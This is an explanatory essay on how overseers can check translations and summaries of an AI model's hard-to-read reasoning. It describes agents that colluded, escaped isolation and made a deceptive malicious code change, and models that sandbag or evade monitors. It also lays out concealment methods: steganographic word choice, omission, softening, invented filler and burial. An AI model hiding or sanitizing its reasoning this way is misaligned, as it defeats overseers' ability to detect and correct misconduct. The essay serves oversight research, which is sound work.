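# When an AI model translates or decodes its own output for its overseer

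## What happens when a model translates for its own overseer

AI models write a lot of text that the people responsible for them cannot read. Some is in a human language that nobody on the team speaks, some is working notes in abbreviations that hardly anyone but the model can follow, and some is ordinary English that would take a person more than a year to read. People usually ask an AI model to translate or explain the text, and the model best able to do so is often the one that wrote it, or a closely related model. The overseer (the person, team or monitoring system that judges the model's output) then reads the answer instead of the original.

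The *monitored model* is the model under oversight. The *source* is the text it wrote, and the *rendering* is the translation, decoding or summary of that text that reaches the overseer. A *same-family model* shares a base model, training data or a developer with the monitored model. An *untrusted translator* is one that the overseer has no good reason to rely on to convey the source's meaning. Because the term describes the overseer's evidence, an untrusted translator may still be honest.

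Much of the text in question is *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down your working on a hard math problem. A model can do only so much in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and takes that note back in as input for the next step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why overseers care in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, and in a Transformer any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point, so a model must write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks. By default people can understand this text, because models learn to write from human writing, but the design doesn't guarantee it, and a model could in principle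 use words with meanings that nobody else can decode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 already describes that model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than its predecessors', with more jargon.

### Translating, decoding and summarizing

Faithfulness asks for something different in each of these tasks.

The Supreme Court of Nevada's *Code of Professional Responsibility* requires an interpreter to give a complete and accurate version "without altering, omitting anything from, or adding anything to" the original, and without explanation. For translation between human languages, an overseer can hold a translator to this standard, at least in principle, by checking the work with dictionaries or other speakers of the language.

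A standard for decoding a private notation is harder to define. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models working through long tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages during tests in which they should have worked in isolation, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research examined the records. One message, reproduced in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reads `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent was asking for ideas because its task was to exploit a particular bug, and no other part of the program used that bug's output. A decoder who followed the Nevada rule would have to hand over the string more or less unchanged. A useful decoding adds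 words, which can introduce mistakes, so each added word should be supported by something in the notation or in the work the agent was doing, and guesses should be marked as guesses. METR marked its guesses when it paraphrased agents' reasoning, putting angle brackets around the parts whose meaning the investigators were unsure of.

A summary leaves things out by design, so it should be assessed by whether anything omitted would have changed the overseer's judgment, and whether the remaining wording is as strong as the original's. Meeting this standard depends on the summarizer knowing what the overseer would care about. A summary also gives the overseer the least to check against, because an omitted sentence has no counterpart in the summary to compare with the original, as a translated passage would.

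The distinction between legibility and coverage helps with all three tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades reasoning text from 0 to 4 on each. Legibility is whether the user who wrote the prompt could follow the text without outside help, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in the wrong language gets the lowest legibility score, but it can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who translates or decodes it finds every step. An overseer may therefore have a complete record of the reasoning even if they can't read it. But the coverage score is only as reliable as the expert, which is a problem when the expert is the model being examined.

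### The translator's stake in the text

When a model translates its own notes for its overseer, the text is evidence about the model's conduct, unlike a Portuguese contract, which has no bearing on the model. If the notes record a broken rule, an accurate translation may lead the developer to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. The same is true to a lesser degree when the translator is another model from the same family, because the overseer may judge the translator's conduct by that of the model that wrote the notes.

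This conflict of interest can arise even in a model with no feelings about its future. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who train a reasoning model by its results reward the final answer and don't directly supervise the chain of thought, so the chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. When a model translates its notes for an overseer, the translation is itself an answer, so all the training to look helpful and harmless applies to it. This argument is based on how training works, not on measurements, but it gives a reason to expect a slant even from a model with no plan to deceive anyone.

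The Hugging Face investigation is the nearest thing to a documented case. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of it, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators tried to spot-check but, by METR's own account, had to defer to substantially. This was a milder problem than a true private language would pose, because the transcripts were mostly in recognizable English and a patient human could have worked through any one passage.

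### Three ways to get a bad rendering

The translator may simply be unable to do the job. METR reports that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and that another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators overlooked some of the errors for a while and expect that others remain.

A translator may also be able to read the source but distort it out of habit, most likely learned in training. For example, a model that has learned to be tactful about people's work may describe an agent's work too generously. Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and METR worries that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deceptive behavior. METR does not trace this to training, so tact is only a plausible explanation. A habit of refusing can also distort a translation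 by leaving passages out. The investigators at first had trouble with filters that stop Sol from handling hacking material, and they call OpenAI's decision to lift them crucial to the work. These filters sit outside the model, but like refusals, they are most likely to remove the dangerous passages.

The last possibility is that Sol intended to conceal something. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis but did not rule this out, because Sol had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity, and reading about the collusion might have made collusion more salient to it. The investigators were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

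These causes are difficult to tell apart from outside, but an overseer can detect a misleading rendering without knowing its cause. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, under an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the matter, thought the first might have *overstated* the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR judged the first account substantially misleading, while noting that it had no specific evidence of intent in either agent. A check on a rendering compares what the overseer was led to believe with the content of the source, and the result is the same whether the translator was incapable, tactful or dishonest.

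An overseer should reject a bad rendering without waiting for proof of motive, but the cause does matter later, when someone has to decide what to do about the translator. A better prompt may fix a misreading, and METR got somewhat better results by adjusting its prompts. Prompting would be a poor remedy for deliberate concealment, because a translator that is hiding something might behave well exactly where it expects a check.

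### How courts treat an interpreter with a stake

Courts have long had to rely on interpreters whom the judge cannot understand, and they have rules about interpreters' conflicts of interest. Canon 3 of Minnesota's rules for court interpreters requires impartiality and the disclosure of any real or perceived conflict. The official commentary lists circumstances that an interpreter must disclose, including being a friend or relative of a party, having any interest that the outcome of the case would affect, and having worked as an investigator for one side. A monitored model translating its own notes has an interest in the outcome, and a more direct one than a party's friend or relative would have, because its position is like that of a defendant acting as the court's interpreter.

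In Minnesota, an interpreter who has disclosed a conflict of interest may still serve if they can work objectively and the judge and all the parties consent. METR came close to this arrangement in its report by using an interpreter with a conflict of interest, disclosing the conflict, and explaining how it might have affected the findings.

Courts will not accept every interpreter. In *Prince v. Beto* (1970), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reviewed a Texas burglary trial whose complaining witness was deaf and mute. The trial court had appointed her husband to interpret for her, over the defendant's objection. According to later decisions excerpted in the legal database vLex, the Fifth Circuit found the appointment fundamentally unfair and quoted a 1926 Alabama ruling that "a disinterested interpreter should be provided if possible".

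The comparison with AI fails at the last two words of that ruling, because a court can usually hire another interpreter. An overseer with a page of a model's private shorthand may find that no one else can read it, and that the candidates most likely to manage it are the least independent. METR saw agents understand one another's messages at once even when the messages seemed to contain too little context. It suggests that the agents may already have shared the context, as copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If that is right, models similar to the monitored one, such as a second copy of it, will tend to read the shorthand better but also have a greater conflict of interest.

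*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers having a model translate its own reasoning and using a separate model that only translates. It suggests that models able to reason in both legible and illegible formats "could serve as their own interpreters", but also makes the case for a translator with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). With a separate translator, the reasoning model would have less scope to hide what it is doing, unless it deceived or colluded with the translator. The paper leaves open how to tell a faithful translation from a plausible but wrong one.

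It is unclear whether the Hugging Face investigators could have used another developer's model, a question commenters raised under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's posting on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought the method might be fine for now but would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. METR concedes much of this in its caveats, but argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI readers.

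### Two thousand passages

In a hypothetical case, an agent has worked for some weeks on a company's software and left 2,000 passages of notes in a shorthand that the staff cannot read. Such shorthand is plausible. *The unintelligibility is ours* gives an informal impression that some models' reasoning, before safety training, resembles personal shorthand that has evolved over time and that probably no one else could read. Twenty of the agent's passages record an action that its instructions forbade, such as opening an off-limits database. The staff do not know that there are twenty, or which ones they are, and they ask the agent to translate all 2,000.

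Suppose the model translates 1,980 passages perfectly and gets the other twenty wrong, so that the translation never mentions the database. It would score 99%, and anyone grading by overall accuracy would rate the work highly. A translator that garbled 100 harmless passages but got those twenty right would score 95% and be far more useful to the staff.

Each of the causes can produce the 99% result. The agent may be running in a fresh session with no memory of the project, and misread the abbreviation for the database wherever it appears. It may write "checked the records" where the note says that it went into records it had no permission to see. Or it may recognize the twenty passages for what they are and replace them with something dull. If it left them out instead, the staff could notice by counting 1,980 translations where they expected 2,000. They couldn't check this way if they had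 asked for a two-page summary.

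## Establishing who can read the text

The staff with 2,000 passages of shorthand took them straight to the agent that wrote them, which should have been their last resort. An overseer should first work out what kind of unreadable text they have, then offer it to other readers, starting with those least connected to the monitored model. A fluent translation can influence how people read the source afterwards, so an independent attempt is more useful if it comes before the monitored model's version.

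### Three kinds of unreadable reasoning

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz proposes two questions for sorting such text. Can you tell that something is happening in the text that you do not understand? If the model spelled out its reasoning as clearly as possible, would you understand it?

In *linguistic drift*, the model has moved away from language that people can read, but people are still capable of understanding its reasoning. The `zzHELP` message from the Hugging Face incident is a mild example, because an ordinary reader can follow METR's explanation of it. Translation can help here, though it may take a lot of text. Schulz still counts a text as drifted if people could work out its meaning from a larger collection of the model's reasoning. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 uses the word "autop" in its chain of thought,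 apparently for almost anything to do with the software that runs and grades its tests. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from one use, but might work it out by comparing a few dozen.

In *alien reasoning*, the model uses concepts that people don't have. Reading its text is like reading a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics without the training. Even a clear restatement would do little for such a reader, who needs to learn the subject. A translation might still tell an overseer which file the model meant to change, for example, but not why. Schulz expects this problem only in very capable models.

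In *steganography*, a model hides its reasoning in text that looks normal, so the reader can't tell that anything is missing. For example, a model describing a plan might choose between calling it firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. A choice among eight words can carry three bits of information, as a commenter pointed out under 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025). A French translation would keep the plan but probably lose the three bits, and the overseer would have had no reason to ask for a translation. 1a3orn doubted that a model would develop such a code, because the eight words already differ in meaning and models have difficulty hiding their reasoning even when researchers try to teach them to do it.

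An overseer can test for steganography without reading the hidden message. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe rewording a model's reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning, then checking whether the model does worse at the task. If it does, the model relied partly on the exact wording, and the overseer would learn that something is hidden but not what it is.

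Schulz's second question is hard to answer in practice, because the overseer must first see a clear restatement, which has to come from someone who can read the text. If the monitored model's explanation is muddled, the reasoning may be alien, or the model may be unable or unwilling to translate it well. Any classification should therefore stay provisional until several readers have tried to restate the text. The classes also overlap, since a model could hide alien concepts in ordinary-looking text. Some strange text may have no meaning at all. It would look like drift to a reader, but under Schulz's criteria it counts as encoded reasoning only if removing it would hurt the model's performance.

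### Trying the most independent readers first

When text looks like drift, the overseer should first ask people to read it, such as staff who know the project or speakers of any foreign language it contains. They are more likely to understand it than its appearance suggests, because some of what looks like a private code imitates hurried human notes.

DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose reasoning anyone can read, is a good example. On long logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it starts to drop verbs and spaces and to shorten the animals' names. These abbreviations often save no tokens, which suggests that the model isn't inventing a more efficient language, even though DeepSeek penalizes long reasoning during training. "Dg" takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full. The model also occasionally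 uses Chinese words, which usually make sense in context.

Mistakes in such text can also help show who can read it. In one transcript, a Chinese phrase ended in the wrong character, which sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by spelling out its sounds, but a language model doesn't type. The model most likely learned the mistake from people's quick notes, and people who write such notes can probably read the model's text.

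Models from other developers come next. They should get a large sample of the text rather than one passage at a time, because they may need to compare many uses of a word. Schulz points out that people may understand reasoning that a trusted model can't, but a trusted model could also become better at this than people, so if one fails, it is still worth trying the other. Other models from the monitored model's own family, such as an earlier version, come after those from other developers, and the monitored model itself comes last.

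The most independent readers may also be the least able, as the Hugging Face case suggested. The overseer can stop at the first reader who passes a test of competence, such as the one at the end of this section. Readers who fail may still be useful. If an outside model has worked out the meanings of thirty abbreviations from context, the overseer can look for those meanings in any translation the monitored model later provides.

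### Whether a model can read its own strange text

A model may not understand everything it writes. The best-known evidence comes from informal trials with o3, whose chain of thought sometimes fills up with words like "marinade", "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim".

In one trial, a user gave o3 the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", made up of o3's own favorite words, asked it to think about the phrase until it figured it out, and then read its chain of thought. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle set by somebody else. It counted the letters in each word and turned the counts into new letters. It shifted the words' initials along the alphabet, and it replaced the words with synonyms to see whether the synonyms' initials spelled anything. At one point it suggested that the phrase was nonsense. Then it began to produce the same kind of text itself,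 writing one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row before moving on. It later fell into several more such loops, and it never remarked on the resemblance between the phrase and its own writing.

A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at length replied that this doesn't show whether the model can use such words while it reasons. OpenAI's models keep reasoning, answers and users' messages in separate channels. o3 learned to produce these words in its reasoning channel, so it may handle them quite differently in a user's message. The user who ran the trials acknowledged that the evidence was hard to summarize and was not fully convinced by it either.

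The reply is good if the question is whether the words do anything for o3. It matters less to an overseer who wants a translation, because a translator has to explain the text on request, with the text supplied as input, and o3 failed to do that. But the trial was harder than a real translation job, since the phrase came without any surrounding text or task. A person might fail to explain a line of their own notes under those conditions. The trial shows that the author of a text can be a poor reader of it, but not how often this happens.

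Experiments with deliberately taught codes suggest that a model can use text that outsiders can't follow. Schulz describes work in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help in hiding their reasoning from a monitor. Models given a specific plan had some success, and plans found by automated search worked better than plans written by people. With enough reinforcement learning (training that makes successful attempts more likely), the models evaded the monitor completely. Skaf and colleagues found that when training penalizes particular strings of text, a model can learn to encode its reasoning and then encode things that nobody had penalized. However, as of October 2025, Schulz knew of no model that did this to a significant degree without being instructed or trained to.

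### Whether the strange words mean anything

A translator can recover a text's meaning only if it has one. 1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and the evidence that would point to each. The causes may well occur together, and they have different consequences for translating the text.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | What a translator could recover |
|---|---|---|
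| A new language that helps the model think | Removing the strange words hurts performance a great deal | The reasoning |
| Accidental habits that training happened to reward | Removing the words hurts little or not at all | Nothing |
| Filler that breaks the model out of a rut | The words come in large blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat | Nothing, except that the model was stuck |
| Deliberate concealment | The words are more common where people are likely to check | The reasoning, if the translator is willing |
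| Random drift, as in an isolated human population | Penalizing the strange language costs no performance | The reasoning |
| Learned habits that interfere with each other | The words appear on unusual combinations of topics | Probably very little |

Reinforcement learning can give a model accidental habits. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything the model did in that attempt a little more likely, including any pointless repetition that happened to follow good reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them.

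How often o3 uses the word "marinade" is evidence against deliberate concealment. According to figures that 1a3orn cites, the word is about 8,300 times as frequent in o3's work on science problems as in ordinary human text, and about 6,900 times as frequent in tests of its alignment. If o3 used the word to hide something from its overseers, it should use it more in the alignment tests, where people are more likely to be reading.

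Other words clearly mean something. In one transcript, o3 considers giving deliberately poor predictions but wants to "appear plausible to watchers", evidently meaning people who might check its work. It also writes "Redwood", apparently after the research organization, when it suspects it is being tested. A translator who dropped these words as noise would remove some of the most important information in the text.

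The people who have debated o3's reasoning most closely agree that its long repetitive loops probably do nothing. They disagree about how much of the rest is meaningful, and about whether reinforcement learning tends to push models away from ordinary English unless developers prevent it. Some of o3's reasoning from before its safety training has since become public. It has far fewer loops, which suggests that the safety training caused most of them, but it already contains the unusual vocabulary. Even the meaning of common words is disputed. One reader first thought o3 used "Myself" for the part of itself that reasons, as opposed to the ChatGPT that talks to users, but later had doubts because "I" would mean the same thing in many places.

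Arun Jose's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) provides the most systematic evidence from other models. Jose scored the reasoning of several models for illegibility, with higher scores meaning harder to read. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it readable examples, scored 4.59. Its successor, R1, scored 4.30, and QwQ, from another Chinese developer, scored 3.78. In a comment on 1a3orn's post before the paper came out, Jose suggested that the strange words are not part of the reasoning itself but are still slightly useful, perhaps because each one gives the model another step of computation. He expected performance to fall a little without them, but noted that such a fall would be hard to interpret, since removing the words also makes the text unlike what the model usually produces, and that alone could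 lower performance.

Critics questioned whether R1 had really written some of Jose's examples. Jose reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make R1 produce strings of unrelated words. One heavy user of R1 found its reasoning almost always readable on well-run hosts. The same user thought it odd that R1 and R1-Zero scored almost the same, since DeepSeek had taken steps to make R1 more legible. Jose replied that, as he remembered it, the hosts that returned readable text were running a compressed version of R1, and that he got illegible text fairly consistently from the others. The exchange leaves R1's score in doubt but doesn't affect the evidence from o3, which the critic agrees is strange.

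Before looking for a translator, an overseer should rule out a technical fault by running the same task again on a system known to work properly. Gibberish in the model's answers as well as its reasoning is a sign of such a fault. The overseer should also let the translator say that a passage has no recoverable meaning. If a translator turns a dozen repetitions of "vantage illusions parted" into a fluent sentence about the task, it has probably invented the sentence.

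### Legibility in late 2026

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes measurements by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, more than thirty times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. A bilingual reader could probably read most of them.

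OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's at most output lengths. A full-context monitor sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganography in Astra's reasoning, and it stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

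Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation, but called the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models." They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought slightly better than an earlier Mythos model when given the most effective prompt. Anthropic's recent system cards still report some unfaithful reasoning, meaning text that doesn't match how the model reached its answer, though the more powerful models do better on this measure.

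A text can therefore be readable and still leave out what an overseer needs, and no translator can restore reasoning that the model never wrote down. This is more of a concern with Astra because, according to OpenAI, the range of tasks it can do without any chain of thought has "greatly expanded". For such tasks, the overseer has to turn to other evidence, such as the model's actions.

Translation is still necessary, however. In a recent report on misaligned behavior by its agents, OpenAI printed extracts from the agents' reasoning alongside what it called "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman presume it added the interpretations because readers would have found the originals hard to follow. Printing both at least lets outsiders compare them.

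These accounts rest mainly on the developers' own tests. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report something about legibility but define and measure it differently, so their results don't show whose models are easiest to read. They recommend that all developers report legibility on a 0-to-4 scale like the one described earlier, using a model whose ratings have been shown to match people's. Without that check, a model could give high marks to text that only models can read.

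### Testing a reader on passages with known meaning

Before relying on any reader, an overseer can test it on passages whose meaning they already know. An agent's log records the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent, so when a note comes right before an unusual action, the overseer can infer much of the note's meaning from the log. If the agent wrote a line of shorthand and then deleted a particular backup, a competent translation of that line should probably mention the backup.

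In the hypothetical case, the staff could pick 40 such notes from the 2,000. They would give a candidate the notes without the log, ask for a translation of each, and count how many translations match what the agent did next. If the candidate is the monitored model, it should work in a fresh session so that it can't recall its actions instead of reading the notes.

The count means little without a comparison, because a candidate that knows the project could often guess correctly that the agent was running tests. The staff should also ask the candidate to guess each action from the surrounding material with the note removed. A candidate that gets 30 of the 40 right without the notes and 32 with them is hardly reading them, while one that goes from 10 to 34 is getting a lot from the text. Choosing notes about rare actions makes guessing harder.

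Schulz proposes a related test as part of a plan to train a translator model. Researchers would teach a model with readable reasoning to replace certain words with others, and then check whether the translator can reverse the replacements. The advantage is that the researchers would know the meaning of every word, whereas a log records only what an agent did. But a taught code may be much simpler than a shorthand that developed over weeks of work.

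The log also contains little evidence of motive. It may show that the agent opened a database, but the fact that the agent knew this was forbidden appears only in the note. A translator could leave that out and still pass the test. Some notes will also describe plans that the agent dropped, so staff should check each mismatch before counting it as an error.

A pass shows that the candidate can read the text, but not that it will translate the twenty incriminating passages honestly. The staff can't include those passages in the test because they don't yet know which ones they are. A failure doesn't prove that the candidate can't read the text, either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on purpose without detection. The other readers' results can help the staff interpret a failure. If an outside model with no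 special knowledge of the project translates 30 of the 40 notes correctly, and the agent that wrote them translates only 12, the staff should ask why.

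## Knowing the ways a rendering can mislead

A translator that can read the notes may still mislead the staff, by mistake or on purpose. It can do this in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. Suppose an accurate translation of one of the twenty incriminating notes is: "Test data too thin. Customer database is off limits, but I got in with the admin password and copied 400 records. Leave this out of the report." The staff might receive any of the following versions instead.

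| Failure | What the staff receive |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Test data too thin." |
| Softening | "Test data a bit thin. Stretched my access slightly to borrow 400 records from the customer database. No need to mention it." |
| A vaguer word | "Test data too thin. One resource is off limits, but I got in with the admin password and copied 400 items. Leave this out of the report." |
| A changed agent or intention | "Test data too thin. Customer database is off limits, but the administrator got in and copied 400 records for me." |
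| Invented filler | "Test data too thin. Generated 400 extra test records and ran everything again. All tests pass." |
| Burial | The accurate translation, on page 31 of a 60-page document about routine test runs |

*Selective omission* leaves out content that would concern the overseer. A *sanitized rendering* keeps the topic but removes or softens the incriminating details, for example by making the break-in sound like a small favor.

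### What each failure leaves behind

An omission leaves part of the source untranslated. If a whole passage is missing, the staff can detect this by counting passages. If only part of a passage is missing, they can ask the translator to match its translation to the shorthand piece by piece, then look for unmatched marks. They can also have the English translated back into shorthand, which should come out shorter than the original note if something was omitted.

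A softened translation still has a counterpart for every statement in the note, so it leaves no such gap. To detect the softening, the staff would need to get a second translation from an independent reader and compare how serious the conduct sounds in each. Honest translators also differ in tone, so one mild phrase proves little.

A vaguer word may be easier to catch, because the evidence is elsewhere in the 2,000 passages. The agent probably used the same abbreviation for the customer database in harmless notes. If the translator wrote "customer database" in those and "one resource" in this passage, a word search will show the inconsistency. A translator could avoid this by being vague everywhere, but then it would do worse on a test of competence.

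The agent's log should contradict the claim that the administrator copied the records, because it lists the commands the agent ran. The log is much less useful for detecting a changed intention, since it contains little evidence of motive. Another reader of the note could catch that change, and so could a test with a planted passage whose meaning the staff already know.

Invented filler can also conflict with the log, which in this case would contain no newly generated test records. The staff can ask which marks in the note support each phrase, but a dishonest translator could make up that answer too. An independent reader of the note is unlikely to invent the same story.

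Checking a translation for errors won't reveal burial, because every sentence is accurate. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that reasoning can be accurate and still make errors hard for a reader to spot. The staff have to test themselves, for instance by having a colleague insert an alarming passage on page 31 and seeing whether anyone reports it.

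A summary can be a very good remedy for burial if it contains the right sentences. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's reasoning with a list of key sentences no longer than that reasoning. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on HotpotQA, a standard set of questions, and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on another set, MuSiQue. But the researchers already knew which sentences supported the correct answers, while the staff don't know which of the agent's notes matter. If they ask the translator for a summary, they let the party they are trying to check choose what goes in it.

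### Why reviewers overlook missing text

With 2,000 passages to compare, the staff will probably ask a second model to look for omissions. Models have a poor record at this, even when the comparison involves no translation.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 test items came from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The score, called F1, is high only if a model finds most of the missing pieces without listing pieces that are still there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes, which are closest to what the staff would be checking.

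Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing original ones, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software changes. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the Transformer's attention mechanism, which picks out relevant pieces of the text in front of it and has nothing to pick out where text is missing. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a visible marker at each gap, which supports this explanation. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 7.9%, and the reasoning was nearly three times as long as the average document.

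These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But the staff's task is harder than the test. The models tended to do worse when less was missing, and in the staff's case that is only twenty passages out of 2,000, or 1%. The test also used exact copies, so an ordinary file-comparison program could have found every missing line, but no such program can compare shorthand with English.

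Later work suggests that some of the improvement in newer models is misleading. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers in which wrong entries had been planted or correct ones removed. Small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) were six to seven times better at detecting wrong entries than missing ones. When two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10–15% of the time. For GPT-5.1 the ratio fell to about 1.4 or 1.5, but the paper attributes this to a greater willingness to suggest additions, not a better ability to find what is missing. A reviewer that suggests additions to every list will sometimes name a missing entry by luck.

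Reports of omissions are also hard to confirm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI judges that look for errors in AI-written medical notes. A panel checked the possible errors and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions. The researchers also ran an automated search for a better prompt. The winning prompt told the judge to go through a list of what a note should contain and look for each item, which turns a search for a gap into a series of ordinary lookups.

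The staff can use the same approach. They can use the log to list the files, accounts and messages that the translation should mention, then look for each one. They can also require a numbered entry for each of the 2,000 passages, with a visible mark wherever the translator has left something untranslated. Numbering makes a missing entry easy to spot, but the staff would still be relying on the translator to mark any sentence it left out of an entry.

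### Innocent reasons for unchanged actions

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how well having the complete log protects a reader from a sanitized rendering. They used records of AI agents that had cheated on coding tasks by passing the automatic check without doing the intended work. A monitor (an AI model that reads such records and flags suspicious ones) was given both the agent's stated reasoning and its actions. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an innocent version and left every command and output unchanged.

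In a random sample of 150 cheating cases, the monitor's catch rate fell from 98% to 73%. About 77% of the cheating was visible in the actions alone, so the reasoning hardly mattered. In the remaining 23%, where a monitor that saw only the actions had missed the cheating, the catch rate fell from 96% to 4%, or 8 cases out of 209. The overall rate obscures this failure, just as the 99% score did for the translation that got all twenty incriminating passages wrong.

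Changes in wording explain only a small part of the fall in the catch rate. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning but kept its meaning, the rate went from 91% to 85%, in a sample of only 33. When they removed the vocabulary of cheating but kept the rest, it was 56%. A false account of the agent's intentions therefore lowered the catch rate far more than missing keywords did.

The deception was also hard to detect. A separate judge scored the innocent versions 0.96 for the accuracy of their claims about commands and outputs, against 0.97 for the originals. A monitor told to check the reasoning against the commands found no contradictions, because only the stated intention was false. Another monitor was told to distrust the reasoning and judge only the commands, but its average suspicion score still dropped from 0.84 to 0.14. A monitor that had seen two examples of the deception caught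 20% of cases. Of the defenses that Shiromani and Richter tried, only information from outside the record helped much.

The fall from 96% to 4% is close to a worst case. In a separate trial, the researchers told live agents to cheat and adjusted each monitor using honest work by the same model. The monitors caught all 127 cheating attempts, and still caught 124 after the researchers replaced the reasoning with an innocent version. The staff should therefore compare the translation with the log wherever they can, but they shouldn't treat a match as evidence about the agent's motives.

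### The summaries that developers provide

Many people who oversee a model from outside the company that built it never see its reasoning. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally give customers a summary instead, partly to stop competitors from training models on the original. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper and less capable model typically writes the summary. For the Claude models in that study, the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

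Customers seem to have little influence over the summarizer's instructions. A GPT-5.2 user who posted *How to specify what information must appear in the reasoning summaries?* on OpenAI's forum knew how to set the level of detail but asked whether there was any supported way to specify the content. It can also be unclear when a summarizer is involved. A commenter under *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* recalled that Anthropic's system cards used to describe summarizing reasoning that was too long. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer did, and the commenter guessed that Anthropic now summarizes more of the reasoning, perhaps all of it.

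*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that summarizing may remove a model's hedges, changes of direction and corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Stealing Reasoning Traces* contains examples of such distortions. One summary turned a tentative recollection into a definite value. Others presented a check of an answer as an independent derivation. Another covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer, and left out all the mathematics. The researchers used AI to look for suspicious cases and then inspected them by hand, so the examples don't show how often such distortions occur.

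Hedges lost in a rendering may matter a great deal to an overseer. If an agent wrote "I think I'm allowed to open this, not sure", a summary that reads "confirmed that access was permitted" would hide that the agent went ahead while unsure.

Sometimes the summary is missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of OpenAI models on human rights cases, reports empty summaries in 50%, 20% and 7% of calls under its three prompt settings, although the models had used thousands of tokens on reasoning in those calls.

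Summaries also may not help readers much. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admission tests, with help from a model. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning alongside its answer did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

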